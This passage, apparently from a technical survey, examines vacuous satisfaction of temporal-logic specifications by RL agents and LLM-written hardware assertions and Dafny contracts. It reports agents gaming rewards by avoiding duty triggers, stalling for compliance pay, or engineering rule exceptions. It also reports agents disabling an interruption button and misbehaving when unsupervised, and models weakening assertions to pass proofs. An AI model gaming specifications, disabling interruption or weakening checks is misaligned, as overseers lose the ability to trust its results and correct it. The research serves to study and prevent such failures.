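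If the trace is infinite and a robot that switches off stays forever in a state labelled "off", every duty it left unfinished counts as a violation. A courier that stops while holding a parcel never delivers it, so it violates the response formula, and one that stops after a single delivery violates G F deliver. But the infinite trace also strengthens the incentive to switch off to avoid hazards. With a 1% risk of collision at every step, a robot that keeps running will eventually collide with probability 1, so only robots that switch off can score above zero on G ¬collision. If the designer forbids "off", every policy scores zero. It is better to require both G(off → mail room empty) and F off. A courier that needs 100 steps to clear the mail room then scores 0.37, and one that switches off while parcels are waiting scores zero.

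Weinhuber and colleagues use LTLf+, a logic that keeps the finite-trace formulas but specifies whether some, every, infinitely many, or all but finitely many finite prefixes of an infinite run must satisfy them. The synthesis rule that rewards one safe step corresponds to "some". If every prefix must satisfy G ¬collision, a collision at the second step violates the requirement. For G(pickup → F deliver), the right choice is "infinitely many", because a prefix satisfies the formula exactly when no delivery is pending at its end.

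Infinite traces also make learning harder. Yang and colleagues prove that for infinite-horizon objectives, no finite number of interactions with an environment can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in general. Some algorithms do give this guarantee for objectives that are decided within a finite number of steps. A designer who switches to infinite traces to stop the agent from ending episodes early therefore loses the guarantee.

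### Has a trained agent done this?

No published case appears to exist of an agent that was trained on a temporal formula and learned to satisfy it by ending its runs early. Bacchiani used a fixed horizon, which ruled this out, and Camacho and colleagues constructed the robot vacuum cleaner example to explain a problem in synthesis. The semantics and the hazard calculation show that ending early can be optimal, but they don't show how often training would find that strategy.

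The closest evidence concerns ordinary rewards, where a policy learned to avoid early endings rather than seek them. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop, which ended the episode. A policy fine-tuned with the additional reward set to zero throughout still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Nothing penalized the interventions directly, but ending an episode early gave the policy no chance to collect more reward.

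They fixed this by treating the stop as a truncation instead of a termination. The episode still ended, but the learning update included an estimate of the next state's value, as if the run had continued. If an agent is rewarded for satisfying a prohibition, treating the stop as a termination would encourage it to stop early, because it would secure a reward that it could lose by continuing. The same fix might work there, since the agent would receive an estimate of its chances of staying safe instead of the full reward, but the fix would first have to be tested on agents trained with formulas.

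## What has been observed in trained agents?

Trained agents have avoided triggering duties in a few published experiments, all in small simulated worlds. The most detailed experiments are in Bacchiani's preprint. In his main test, agents could either trigger a duty and meet it or avoid the trigger without penalty. Agents trained with a sparse acceptance reward avoided the trigger more often than agents trained with other rewards. The few other reports contain little information about how often such behaviour occurs.

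### Measuring how often a clause mattered

Instead of a yes-or-no vacuity check, Bacchiani measures a proportion. For a part ψ of the formula φ, the conditional vacuity score of a policy π is the share of its successful runs that would still succeed if ψ took its most demanding value, ⊥:

$$V_\psi(\pi) = \Pr\big(\tau \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot] \;\big|\; \tau \models \varphi\big)$$

τ is the trace of a run. The score ranges from 0, when ψ mattered on every successful run, to 1, when it mattered on none. The courier that tosses a coin each morning scores 0.5 for deliver, because half of its successful runs contain no pickup.

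The two FrozenLake routes are easy to score by hand. The formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset), and the part to test is reset. Replacing reset with false turns the last clause into G ¬act, so the stricter formula is

$$F\,\text{goal} \wedge G\,\neg\text{hole} \wedge G\,\neg\text{act}$$

| Route | Original formula | Stricter formula | Score for reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses act, then visits reset | true | false | 0 |
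| Avoids act | true | true | 1 |

An agent that took each route half the time would score 0.5. The score depends on which part we test. If we replace act with true, the run must end on the reset square. Neither route ends there, so both score 0 for act. We have to test the response to find out whether an agent avoids the trigger.

The score ignores failed runs, which can make a careless agent look more vacuous. Suppose the coin-tossing courier starts losing half the parcels it picks up. It still succeeds by staying at the dock on half of all runs, but it now succeeds by delivering on only a quarter. Its score rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although it enters the mail room as often as before. If a policy never satisfies the formula, the score is undefined.

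A high score may come from the environment rather than the agent. If the courier can't fit through the mail-room door, every policy scores 1 for deliver. Bacchiani calculates an environmental floor, the lowest score that any policy can achieve while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. His worlds are small enough that he can find the floor exactly, by listing the possible action plans or by solving a series of linear programs. For the reset clause in FrozenLake, the floor is 0 because the route through act satisfies the formula and makes the clause matter.

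He also compares each agent with the other trained agents that perform about equally well. An agent's matched-reference excess is its score minus the average score of these matched agents. Their satisfaction probabilities must be within 0.02 of the agent's, and their task returns must differ from the agent's by at most 5% of the range of returns. If three matched agents score 1, 1 and 0, their excesses are +0.5, +0.5 and −1.

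Those three numbers add up to zero, as they always do when all the agents are matched with one another. The excess can therefore show that one reward leads to more avoidance than another, but not how common avoidance is.

### FrozenLake: the reward changed the route

Bacchiani trained agents using tabular Q-learning with three rewards: the environment's own task reward, which does not depend on the formula; the sparse acceptance reward; and the sparse reward with his potential-based shaping added (distance shaping). He trained 50 agents with each reward, each agent with a different random seed. Training stopped when an agent's estimates were within a millionth of the exact optimum or when it reached its episode limit.

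The first two columns of results in the table are his. The last column is a reconstruction from his figures.

| Reward | Mean excess for reset | 95% interval | Agents that avoided act (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |

Bacchiani reports that 44 of the 50 agents with the sparse reward had a positive excess, and that one agent with the task reward has no score because it did not satisfy the formula. The map is deterministic, so an agent that always takes its highest-valued action follows a single route and scores either 0 or 1. A positive excess therefore means that the agent avoided act. If all 149 remaining agents are matched with one another, only the counts in the table reproduce the three averages to three decimal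 places.

On these counts, 88% of the agents with the sparse reward avoided the trigger, compared with 57% of those trained on the task alone. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. The early-success hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The counts are weaker evidence than the averages that shaping tends to make agents use the reset clause more than comparable agents do. Bacchiani infers this tendency from the negative excess, but a third of the comparable agents had the sparse reward, and their high scores raise the average. Avoidance was 48% with shaping and 57% with the task reward alone, a difference that could easily arise by chance with 50 agents in each group.

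The 21 agents that crossed act and visited reset under the task reward met the duty because the reset square happened to lie on their way to the goal, as their reward did not include reset. A low vacuity score therefore shows that a clause affected whether a run counts as successful, but not that training on the clause produced the behaviour.

This is the only case in the preprint where equally successful agents differed in vacuity depending on their reward. Bacchiani repeated it with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning settings, and with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. These checks make it less likely that the result was an accident of one setup, but it may not hold on a different map or with a neural network in place of a table. He also added the reset duty to a standard environment himself. The two routes are equally long, so the case is close to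 a perfect tie, whereas in most real tasks meeting a duty takes extra effort.

Agents with the sparse reward also trained for longer, for 3,000 to 50,000 episodes, compared with 500 to 3,000 for agents with shaping. Each agent trained until it met the same performance standard. This is a reasonable way to compare rewards, but it means the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of longer training.

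### Tasks where the reward made no difference

In Taxi, an agent must pick up a passenger and drop her off. Bacchiani added a maintenance rule to this standard task:

G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R)

Under visit_R, a taxi that triggers a maintenance warning must afterwards visit location R. All the trained agents completed the journey without triggering the warning, so they all score 1 for visit_R. We learn nothing from this score about whether they would go to R if a warning occurred.

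Agents trained only on the task reward also avoided the warning, so the formula does not explain the choice of route. Bacchiani calls the result invariance, meaning that the clause played the same role whatever the reward. He applies this label either when a calculated floor shows that the environment forces the outcome or when all the trained agents behave alike. The second condition is much weaker. Taxi had only five agents per reward, and a behaviour that 18% of agents would adopt has a 5% chance of not appearing among 15 agents.

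OfficeWorld is a grid in which an agent collects coffee and mail and takes them to an office. One clause, G ¬decoration, forbids the agent from stepping on squares with decorations. The map has an equally good route around these squares, and agents took it under all three rewards. The clause was idle, meaning the agents would have avoided the decorations without it.

The vacuity score can't detect idleness of this kind. As with the courier's G ¬collision, replacing the forbidden event with true gives a formula that no run satisfies, so the clause scores 0 for every successful agent. Bacchiani's conclusion rests on the detour being free and on agents without the formula also taking it.

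A second OfficeWorld test concerned the order of the errands. The formula accepts coffee before mail or mail before coffee, and both orders earn the same return. Agents used both orders, and each half of the "or" was vacuous in about half of the results. The reward had no clear effect on which half was vacuous. This vacuity is harmless because the designer wanted to permit either order, and an agent that fetches the coffee first does not need the clause that allows mail first.

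The water tank, whose dynamics force the controller to keep switching its valve, gave the opposite result. Agents trained with the sparse and shaped rewards satisfied the formula almost every time and scored 0 on both clauses that set a minimum time between switches, so the triggers occurred and the controllers met the requirements. This is the preprint's clearest evidence of agents doing what a conditional clause requires, though in an environment where they could not avoid triggering it.

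Every formula Bacchiani trained agents on, apart from the water tank's, contains an unconditional goal, such as F goal or F visit_all_colors. An agent that stood still would fail all of these formulas. His results therefore concern agents that do the main task but avoid a side duty. They don't test whether an agent would learn to stay at the dock like the parked courier.

### Learning failures and conflicting objectives

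Several of Bacchiani's other results concern agents that failed to satisfy the formula or satisfied it only sometimes. These results are easy to mistake for evidence about vacuity.

| Environment | Task reward | Sparse acceptance | Distance shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller shield grid | 0 of 28 agents learned to satisfy the formula | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| Larger shield grid | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
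| Absent Supervisor | satisfaction probability 0.5 in all 50 | 0.5 in all 50 | 1 in all 50 |
| Safe Interruptibility | 47 of 50 pressed the forbidden button | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Whisky-and-Gold | 27 of 50 always satisfied the formula | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

In the two shield grids, an agent must visit the required colours while avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving enemy. The task-only agents trained for up to a million episodes and the sparse-reward agents for up to two million, but none succeeded. An agent that almost never completes the main task by accident gets no sparse reward to learn from, whether or not it avoids the trigger. Sparse acceptance can therefore lead an agent to avoid the trigger when success is easy to find, and can prevent it from learning when success is hard to find.

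The last three environments come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small worlds that expose failures in how designers specify tasks. In Safe Interruptibility, an agent can earn more task reward by pressing a button that disables a mechanism for interrupting it. The formula is F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed. Each group of agents mostly did what its reward encouraged. Most of the task-only agents pressed the button and so violated the formula, while the agents trained on other rewards left it alone and satisfied the formula half the time, the most the environment allows.

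In the Whisky-and-Gold environment, agents failed because they had not trained for long enough. Drinking the whisky makes an agent's later actions unreliable, and the best policy for the task reward avoids it. Only 27 of the 50 agents trained only on the task learned to avoid it reliably within the normal training budget, but a larger budget fixed this.

Absent Supervisor shows why an auditor should look at the satisfaction probability before the vacuity score. Its conditional clause is

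G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment)

where punishment marks conduct that the agent must avoid even when nobody is watching. The agent doesn't control whether the supervisor is there. Suppose the supervisor is absent on half the runs, and an agent always reaches its goal but misbehaves whenever it is alone. Its satisfaction probability is then 0.5, the figure that Bacchiani reports for agents with the task and sparse rewards. All its successful runs are ones with the supervisor present, so the trigger never occurs on them and the clause scores as fully vacuous. Such an agent broke the rule every time it applied, and avoided nothing.

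### An audit of published specifications

Bacchiani also examined 173 task specifications from published work. He asked whether a researcher could find out how a clause affects training by weakening part of it, retraining and comparing the results. He trained no agents on these specifications, so they are not 173 observed cases of vacuity.

Weakening replaces part of a formula with the value that makes the formula easiest to satisfy. In the courier's G(pickup → F deliver), pickup becomes false or deliver becomes true. Either change makes the whole clause true of every run, so both produce the same formula. Bacchiani calls this a collision. Retraining the courier on the weakened formula could show the effect of deleting the clause, but not which of its two parts had mattered.

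The 173 specifications contain 4,526 occurrences of parts that could be tested:

| Result of the check | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening collides with another change | 3,482 | 77% |
| The formula can't hold without this part ("root-necessary") | 1,297 | 29% |
| Passed the syntactic checks | 631 | 14% |

The three counts add up to 5,410 because the first two categories overlap, with at least 884 occurrences in both. No occurrence in the three files of formulas from DeepLTL passed every check.

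The result is a warning about experimental method. Bacchiani's theorem shows that a weaker and a stronger formula can have the same best policies, so a researcher may learn nothing even from an occurrence that passes the checks. The percentages don't measure how often agents satisfy these specifications vacuously.

The kind of specification also matters. DeepLTL supplied 149 of the 173. Jackermeier and Abate designed it to follow new instructions without further training, and their examples mostly tell an agent which coloured zones to reach and which to avoid, as in (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue. An agent can't satisfy this formula by standing still outside the two target zones, and the formula contains no conditional requirement whose trigger the agent could avoid. They do name response as an important class of task, but a collection made up largely of reaching and avoiding would offer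 few chances to observe antecedent avoidance.

### A merchant that stalls for compliance pay

Rewarding compliance with norms, the social, legal and ethical rules that an agent should follow while it pursues its own task, can create a stronger incentive than a tie. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) trained Q-learning agents with a restraining bolt, which adds rewards for LTLf formulas to an agent's ordinary reward. The agent receives this extra reward at every step on which the formula's automaton is in an accepting state, which for a conditional norm includes every step before the trigger occurs.

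Neufeld and colleagues observed that agents prolonged their runs to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles. This is the most direct published report of trained agents giving up useful work because a temporal formula rewarded them while no duty applied. They explain the behavior with a small worked example but don't report how often it occurred.

A merchant travels across a map, earning 50 points for each piece of wood or ore it collects and 100 for each one it sells at a market. The norm G(at_tree → ¬extract) forbids it from taking wood from trees, and the bolt gives it r points for each step on which it has not broken the norm. On the way, bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area. It can fight its way out or keep trying to run away, which always fails.

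Three policies start from the dangerous area. The lawful merchant fights, collects only ore and sells it. The unlawful merchant also takes the wood. The stalling merchant tries to escape 15 times, until the damage ends the run with a penalty of 50 points. It never reaches a tree, so it collects the compliance reward on all 15 steps, while the lawful merchant finishes its journey after ten. The table gives the value of each policy with a discount of 0.9, calculated from their formulas.

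| Reward per step, r | Lawful trade | Trade including wood | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 104 | 753 | 752 | **816** |

No reward r gives lawful trade the highest value. The merchant leaves the wood alone only if r exceeds about 103.1, and it prefers lawful trade to stalling only if r is below about 60.0.

The numbers depend on the discount, and a different one might allow a suitable r. Neufeld and colleagues reply that a designer may already have tuned the discount for the agent's main task. The example also requires that the merchant can make a run longer, which was impossible in Bacchiani's fixed-length episodes.

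Neufeld and colleagues responded by punishing violations and giving no reward for compliance. An idle merchant and a lawful one then both get zero from the norm, so the profits from trade determine which policy scores higher. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) develops this into a method that treats each norm as a separate objective. It proves that a policy that is optimal for every norm minimizes the discounted number of violations of each. An agent that never triggers a norm never violates it, so it meets this standard perfectly. The penalty removes the reward for stalling but gives the agent no reason to take on a duty.

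### A taxi that waits for the speed limit to lapse

Some rules have exceptions, and an agent can escape such a rule by making the exception apply. Suppose a taxi may exceed the speed limit only when it is running late:

G((driving ∧ ¬late) → ¬speeding)

Because the exception is part of the trigger, a taxi that makes itself late makes the trigger false, and the formula no longer restricts its speed. Researchers who study norms call this norm avoidance. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes it as following the formal rules of a norm while getting around its purpose.

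*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a trained taxi agent that waited until evening so that it could speed legally. The taxi had to collect a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid and take her to a building. The rules forbade speeding, except that a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and could drive fast. The agent learned separate estimates of its reward and its violations, and always chose the most rewarding of the actions with the fewest expected violations. After two million training steps, it committed no violations and earned 140.5 points, the maximum possible.

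The taxi gained very little by waiting. Its total fits a pickup worth 45 points, a delivery worth 100 and nine fast moves that each lost half a point. At the legal speed, each of those moves would have lost a full point, so the taxi gained 4.5 points, or about 3%. That was enough because, in this version of the environment, Alcaraz had removed the time penalty for a taxi without a passenger, so the passenger's wait did not lower the total.

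This case shows that an agent can learn to satisfy a rule's wording by manipulating its conditions, but the rules were not temporal formulas. A separate reasoning component weighed arguments for and against applying each rule at each step. The comparison with temporal logic is reasonable because the agent learned only from this component's verdicts, much as a learner does from an automaton's, but the case is evidence about a related method rather than about LTL or STL.

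Alcaraz then constructed six small decision problems with similar loopholes. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. The policy with the highest reward waits at a stop to take on more passengers, then speeds to make up the time. The highest-reward policy behaved as he thought it should in only one of the six problems. Three alternative methods, which also track whether the agent itself caused a rule to lapse, did so in four, five and six problems respectively.

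He built the problems to cover the different ways in which agents can exploit exceptions, so one out of six is not an estimate of how often they do. He also judges correctness by more than the rules. He doesn't object if something outside the agent's control suspends a rule and there is no compliant way to reach the goal. For example, a car may drive on the pavement to get past an obstacle that blocks the only road. He does object if an agent brings about the exception in order to use it, and a record of violations can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

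### A robot that scores well by touching nothing

Published examples are even rarer for STL, although its robustness score gives the clearest incentive to avoid a trigger. The closest appears to be in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), which uses the score to compare several learned policies for a robot arm after training. One requirement is, in effect, that the arm's hand must be at a height of at least 0.25 whenever the contact reading exceeds 100.

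Without contact, the reading is typically about 20, so a run with no contact scores about 80. One policy scored about 80 on most runs because it usually made no contact. Once the robot makes contact, only the height can give it a positive score. If the heights are in metres, a robot that does the job properly, keeping its hand 10 cm above the limit throughout the contact, scores 0.1, about 1/800 of the score for never reaching the object.

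The score did not mislead the evaluators, because they looked at individual runs and took a value near 80 as a sign that the robot had missed. Someone ranking the policies by average robustness could easily have put the policy that missed first. The policies were not trained on this score, so the robot must have made no contact for other reasons, probably a lack of skill.

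## What happens when a language model writes the formula?

A language model that writes the formula can write one that any design would pass, or one whose trigger never occurs. The agents discussed so far had to satisfy somebody else's formula, so they could only change their behaviour. In hardware verification, the language model writes assertions about an existing design, and a model checker tries to prove them.

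About 80% of hardware projects that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). A SystemVerilog assertion normally applies at every clock cycle, so it has an implicit G in front. The symbol `|->` means implication, so G(request → F grant) becomes `request |-> s_eventually grant`.

### Two assertions that test nothing

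The simplest assertion that every design passes is `assert property (1'b1)`, which means "true is true". Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-CodeV-SVA*, use it to explain why a proof doesn't make an assertion useful. They also give a less obvious case from their own machine-written data. A circuit should output the negative of its input when a control signal is on, and the input itself when the signal is off. With shorter signal names, the assertion was:

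`neg |-> (out == -in) and !neg |-> (out == in)`

In SystemVerilog, "and" binds more tightly than the arrow, so the tool reads this as:

`neg |-> (((out == -in) and !neg) |-> (out == in))`

The final comparison now matters only if the control signal is both on and off in the same cycle. That can't happen, so every circuit passes, whatever it outputs. The model checker proved the assertion, and a language model acting as a judge accepted it too.

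The other kind of trivial assertion depends on the design. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, had a language model write 20 assertions from the description of a four-bit adder. Four of them mentioned a signal that the circuit didn't contain. One was:

`!tmp || (sum[0] == ~(a_in[0] ^ b_in[0] ^ cin))`

This assertion is the implication "if tmp is on, the lowest bit of the sum equals the expression on the right". The symbol ~ inverts that expression, so the assertion requires the adder to get the lowest bit wrong. If tmp, the missing signal, never turns on, a correct adder still passes. The assertion's label begins with "vacuous_wrong", so somebody may have requested it as an illustration.

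### How often do models write vacuous assertions?

*HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent measurements. Twelve language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, received the code of 342 hardware modules from a library already used in manufactured chips, and each had one attempt per module to write assertions. On average, 82.1% of the assertions that the tool could evaluate were proved non-vacuously and 2.7% vacuously.

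The vacuous share ranged from 0.1% for Qwen 3.6 Max to 15.4% for MiniMax M2.7, with a median of about 1.4% across models. MiniMax M2.7 was also an outlier in that its code compiled for only 18.8% of the modules. Of its assertions that the tool proved, about one in five was vacuous.

Other studies found higher rates. *LASSO* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write security properties for eight designs and discarded the vacuous ones. Mali and Karfa tested SANGAM and AssertionForge, which both build assertions from a written specification. SANGAM revises its assertions using feedback from the verification tool, while AssertionForge first organises the specification as a graph.

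| Study | Writer | Sample | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Twelve models, one attempt each | 342 modules | 2.7% on average |
| Ankireddy and colleagues | GPT-4o | 377 properties judged correct, eight designs | 5.3% |
| Mali and Karfa | SANGAM | 425 assertions, two designs | 26% |
| Mali and Karfa | AssertionForge | 480 assertions, two designs | 28% |

Mali and Karfa attribute their high rates to invented signal names. A model working from a specification may use a name that the circuit's designer didn't, and a trigger built on that name may never occur. Nie and colleagues gave their models the circuit's code, which contains the right names. That probably explains much of the difference in rates, although the studies also used different designs and counted different things.

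The low figure from Nie and colleagues also depends on their narrow definition of vacuity. They count a proof as vacuous only if the trigger of an implication can never occur, whereas the full replacement test examines every part of a formula. By their definition, a proof of `1'b1` is non-vacuous because the formula has no trigger.

Two further measurements capture some of what this definition misses. Nie and colleagues introduced small faults into the designs, and the assertions detected 70.2% of those that an assertion could reasonably catch. They also found that the assertions covered 36.2% of the formal core, the part of a design that the proofs depend on. A tautology covers nothing, but a precise assertion about a single output may also cover little, so we can't infer from the low coverage how many assertions were trivial. High coverage can also be misleading. Mali and Karfa examined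 sets with formal coverage of 70% to 86%, which they attribute mainly to the vacuous assertions.

### Why a proof is a poor reward

Suppose we train a model to write assertions and reward it whenever the model checker proves one. If a design M satisfies a formula φ, it also satisfies every weaker formula φ′:

$$M \models \varphi \ \text{ and } \ \varphi \Rightarrow \varphi' \quad\text{together give}\quad M \models \varphi'$$

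The model can therefore never lose the reward by weakening an assertion. It gets the reward on every design if it writes "true", the weakest formula, but gets it for an informative assertion only if every detail is right.

Requiring a proof also favors assertions that repeat the design's mistakes, because an assertion that describes a fault passes on the faulty design and one that describes the intended behavior fails. Mali and Karfa gave a language model the code of an adder with a faulty carry. It wrote 14 assertions, only five of which held on the correct adder. Nie and colleagues gave models a faulty module and a correct description in English, and told them to follow the description. In 27 of 211 cases, the resulting assertions all held on the faulty module.

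In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well different rewards separate good assertions from bad ones. They damaged copies of 50 reference assertions, for example by swapping the two sides of the arrow. Such a swap would turn "every request gets a grant" into "every grant comes with a request", which is a different rule, but a reward based on proof alone gave the originals and the swapped copies the same average score. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it has nothing to reinforce when good and bad answers score the same.

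### Comparing the assertion with a reference

Recent work therefore compares the model's assertion with a reference assertion known to be correct, to see whether the two mean the same thing. Zou and colleagues built a checker that assumes the reference and tries to prove the model's assertion, then does the reverse.

| Reference implies candidate? | Candidate implies reference? | Verdict | Weight in training |
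|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equivalent | 1.0 |
| yes | no | candidate is weaker | 0.6 |
| no | yes | candidate is stronger | 0.4 |
| no | no | neither implies the other | 0 |

This separates the swapped copies from the originals, but the partial weights again give credit to trivial assertions. Every reference implies "true", so `1'b1` counts as a weaker candidate and gets 0.6. An assertion that no run can satisfy gets 0.4, because once the tool assumes it, no runs remain on which the reference could fail, and the second comparison passes vacuously.

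The checker also examines only a limited number of steps and returns no result for formulas with an unbounded "eventually". It can therefore compare "a grant within three cycles" with a reference, but not G(request → F grant).

Zou and colleagues used the verdicts in two ways. In eight GRPO runs, the reward came from comparing each attempt with a reference, and most runs used the equivalence checker to do this. In their main method, a larger model that could see the reference showed the smaller model which words to prefer, and the verdicts only selected and weighted the attempts it learned from. A tautology is less dangerous with this method because the larger model supplies the target.

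The main method worked better than GRPO. A commercial equivalence checker accepted 70.9% of the model's answers before this stage of training, 74.7% after the best GRPO run and 78.8% after the main method. The main method reached 77.2% even without selection by verdict, so most of its gain came from the larger model. The benchmark has only 79 tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the stricter count from the paper's own checker, no GRPO run beat the starting model.

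Equivalence checking can also clean training data. Wu and colleagues had a language model write assertions for open-source circuits and kept the 159,000 that a model checker could prove. They then had the model translate each assertion into English and back, and kept only those that came back equivalent to the original. The assertion with the misplaced "and" failed this test because the English description gave the intended rule, so the assertion translated back from it had the brackets in the right places. In a sample of 50 pairs, human experts judged that the description matched the assertion in 68% of cases before this filter and 96% after it. Wu and colleagues also report that training on assertions selected by proof alone made the resulting model significantly worse.

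### A penalty for trivial contracts

*SpecRL* deals with trivial formulas in the reward itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write contracts for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A contract specifies what must be true when somebody calls a piece of code (`requires`) and what the code then guarantees about its result (`ensures`). These formulas are not temporal, because a contract relates the input of one call to its output and does not describe a sequence of steps.

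Contracts have the same two trivial solutions. Any program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`. The precondition `requires false` rules out every call, so the postcondition never has to hold, however strong it is.

The reward has four stages. The model earns 0.05 for producing readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 if the verifier proves the contract. The last 0.50 depends on a set of wrong results that the program could never produce, such as 100 as the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The model earns 0.50 times the fraction of these results that its contract rules out.

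Without a further rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for the first three stages, although it rules out nothing. A serious attempt that compiles but contains one mistake fails verification and earns 0.20. Early in training, when most serious attempts fail, GRPO would therefore reinforce the trivial contract. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give zero to any answer with a vacuous annotation such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. If the filter missed a less obvious version such as `ensures m == m`, it would still earn 0.50.

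Their experiments don't show whether the penalty for trivial contracts matters. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the reward for ruling out wrong results, and again without the reward for verification, but never without the penalty. Removing the reward for ruling out wrong results lowered the share ruled out from 22.2% to 19.1%, which supports rewarding informative contracts.

An example from *SpecRL* also shows a weakness of reference properties. The reference contract for a search program required that a matching item exist if the program returns "found", so a program that always returns "not found" satisfies it vacuously. The reference ruled out only two of eight wrong results, while the contract written by the *SpecRL* model ruled out all eight. Rewarding equivalence to the reference would have taught the model to reproduce the gap. *SpecRL* avoids this by deriving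 the wrong results from the program's behaviour, but if the program has a bug, the reward treats the buggy output as correct.

### Mistakes and exploited rewards

The vacuity rates in the table reflect mistakes, such as invented signal names, rather than learned shortcuts, because none of those studies trained a model to get its assertions proved. Feedback can still push a model towards weaker assertions. When Nie and colleagues let five models revise their work for up to seven rounds, the models tended to fix a failing assertion by deleting or weakening it. This restored the proof rate but sometimes reduced the number of faults detected. On average, fault detection still rose by 10.6 percentage points.

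The GRPO runs offer a better test, because some of them rewarded weaker assertions. Zou and colleagues report a relaxed score that also counts one-sided implications as successes. A model that had learned to write tautologies would score close to 100% on it. The model scored 55.2% after GRPO, the same as before training, and 50.7% in one run that mixed equivalence with textual similarity. Training rewards rose in some runs without better test results, but Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the training tasks used artificial signal names.

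In the clearest measured case of an exploited reward, the model wrote contracts that were too strong rather than too weak. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification, the model's contracts ruled out 29.4% of the wrong results instead of 22.2%, but the verifier could prove fewer of the contracts than before reinforcement learning began. The model had learned to write contracts that were not true of the program, because nothing in the reward penalised false ones.

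An assertion whose trigger never occurs passes for the same logical reason as an agent that avoids its trigger, but the incentives differ. An agent trained on a fixed formula gains by restricting its behaviour more than the formula requires. When a model writes assertions for a fixed design, it gains by requiring less of the design. The 88% avoidance rate in FrozenLake also can't be compared with the 2.7% in *HierSVA*, because the first is a share of agents trained on the formula and the second is a share of assertions from models that received no reward for a proof.

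## How can a specification require the intended work, and when should it?

A specification requires the intended work if it contains a clause that fails unless the machine does that work. Before adding such a clause, the designer has to decide whether she wants the trigger to occur, because a response formula is always satisfied if the trigger never occurs.

### Does the designer want the trigger to occur?

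"If you take an order, deliver it" and "if you start a fire, put it out" both translate to G(trigger → F response). A courier that never takes an order isn't doing its job, whereas one that never starts a fire is doing exactly what it should. The designer would therefore rank the possible outcomes differently for the two rules:

| | Orders | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Best | The robot takes an order and delivers it | The robot starts no fire |
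| Middle | The robot takes no order | The robot starts a fire and puts it out |
| Worst | The robot takes an order and never delivers it | The robot starts a fire and lets it burn |

When the environment controls the trigger, as with requests to an arbiter, the machine deserves neither credit nor blame for whether it occurs.

Other triggers seem to depend only on the environment but also depend on the system's own behavior. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) describes a robot that checks a shop for intruders at night and reports any it finds. The robot detects an intruder only if it goes and looks. A robot that never looks satisfies G(intruder detected → report) because it never detects anyone. The paper's specification therefore also requires the robot to keep patrolling.

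Bacchiani advises that if two policies perform equally well and one satisfies a clause more vacuously, engineers should prefer the other or retrain towards it. This is good advice when the designer wants the trigger to occur, but for the maintenance rule in his Taxi task, it would favour a taxi that sets off maintenance warnings. In his FrozenLake task, the square labelled act exists only to create the duty, so avoiding it is neither good nor bad. The result matters because avoiding the trigger would be harmful in a task where the trigger was useful work.

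### Duties that arise only after a fault

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies when somebody violates another duty, such as the duty to put out a fire you should not have started. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains why standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can't express such obligations. In that logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. A world with a fire is not ideal, even after somebody puts the fire out, so the logic can't express that putting it out is better than letting it burn.

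LTL has a similar problem. Suppose the designer writes

$$G\,\neg\text{fire} \;\wedge\; G(\text{fire} \to F\,\text{extinguished})$$

Every trace that satisfies the first clause also satisfies the second, so the whole formula is equivalent to G ¬fire. A robot that accidentally starts a fire has violated the formula, and nothing it does afterwards can change that. If its only reward is for satisfying the formula, it has no reason to fetch the extinguisher. Likewise, after its first collision the courier has no reason to call for help or deliver the remaining parcels.

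The remedy is to distinguish more than two levels of success. The designer could give a reward of 1 for a run without a fire, r for a run where the robot puts out a fire it started, and 0 if the fire keeps burning. With r between 0 and 1, the robot gains by putting out a fire but would still have done better not to start it. The value of r matters if starting a fire has some benefit. If a shortcut past a candle adds 0.1 to the robot's reward but always knocks the candle over, the robot will take it whenever r is above 0.9.

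*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also suggests basing penalties on how much of a set of norms an agent violates. It leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without further help from the component that supervises its compliance.

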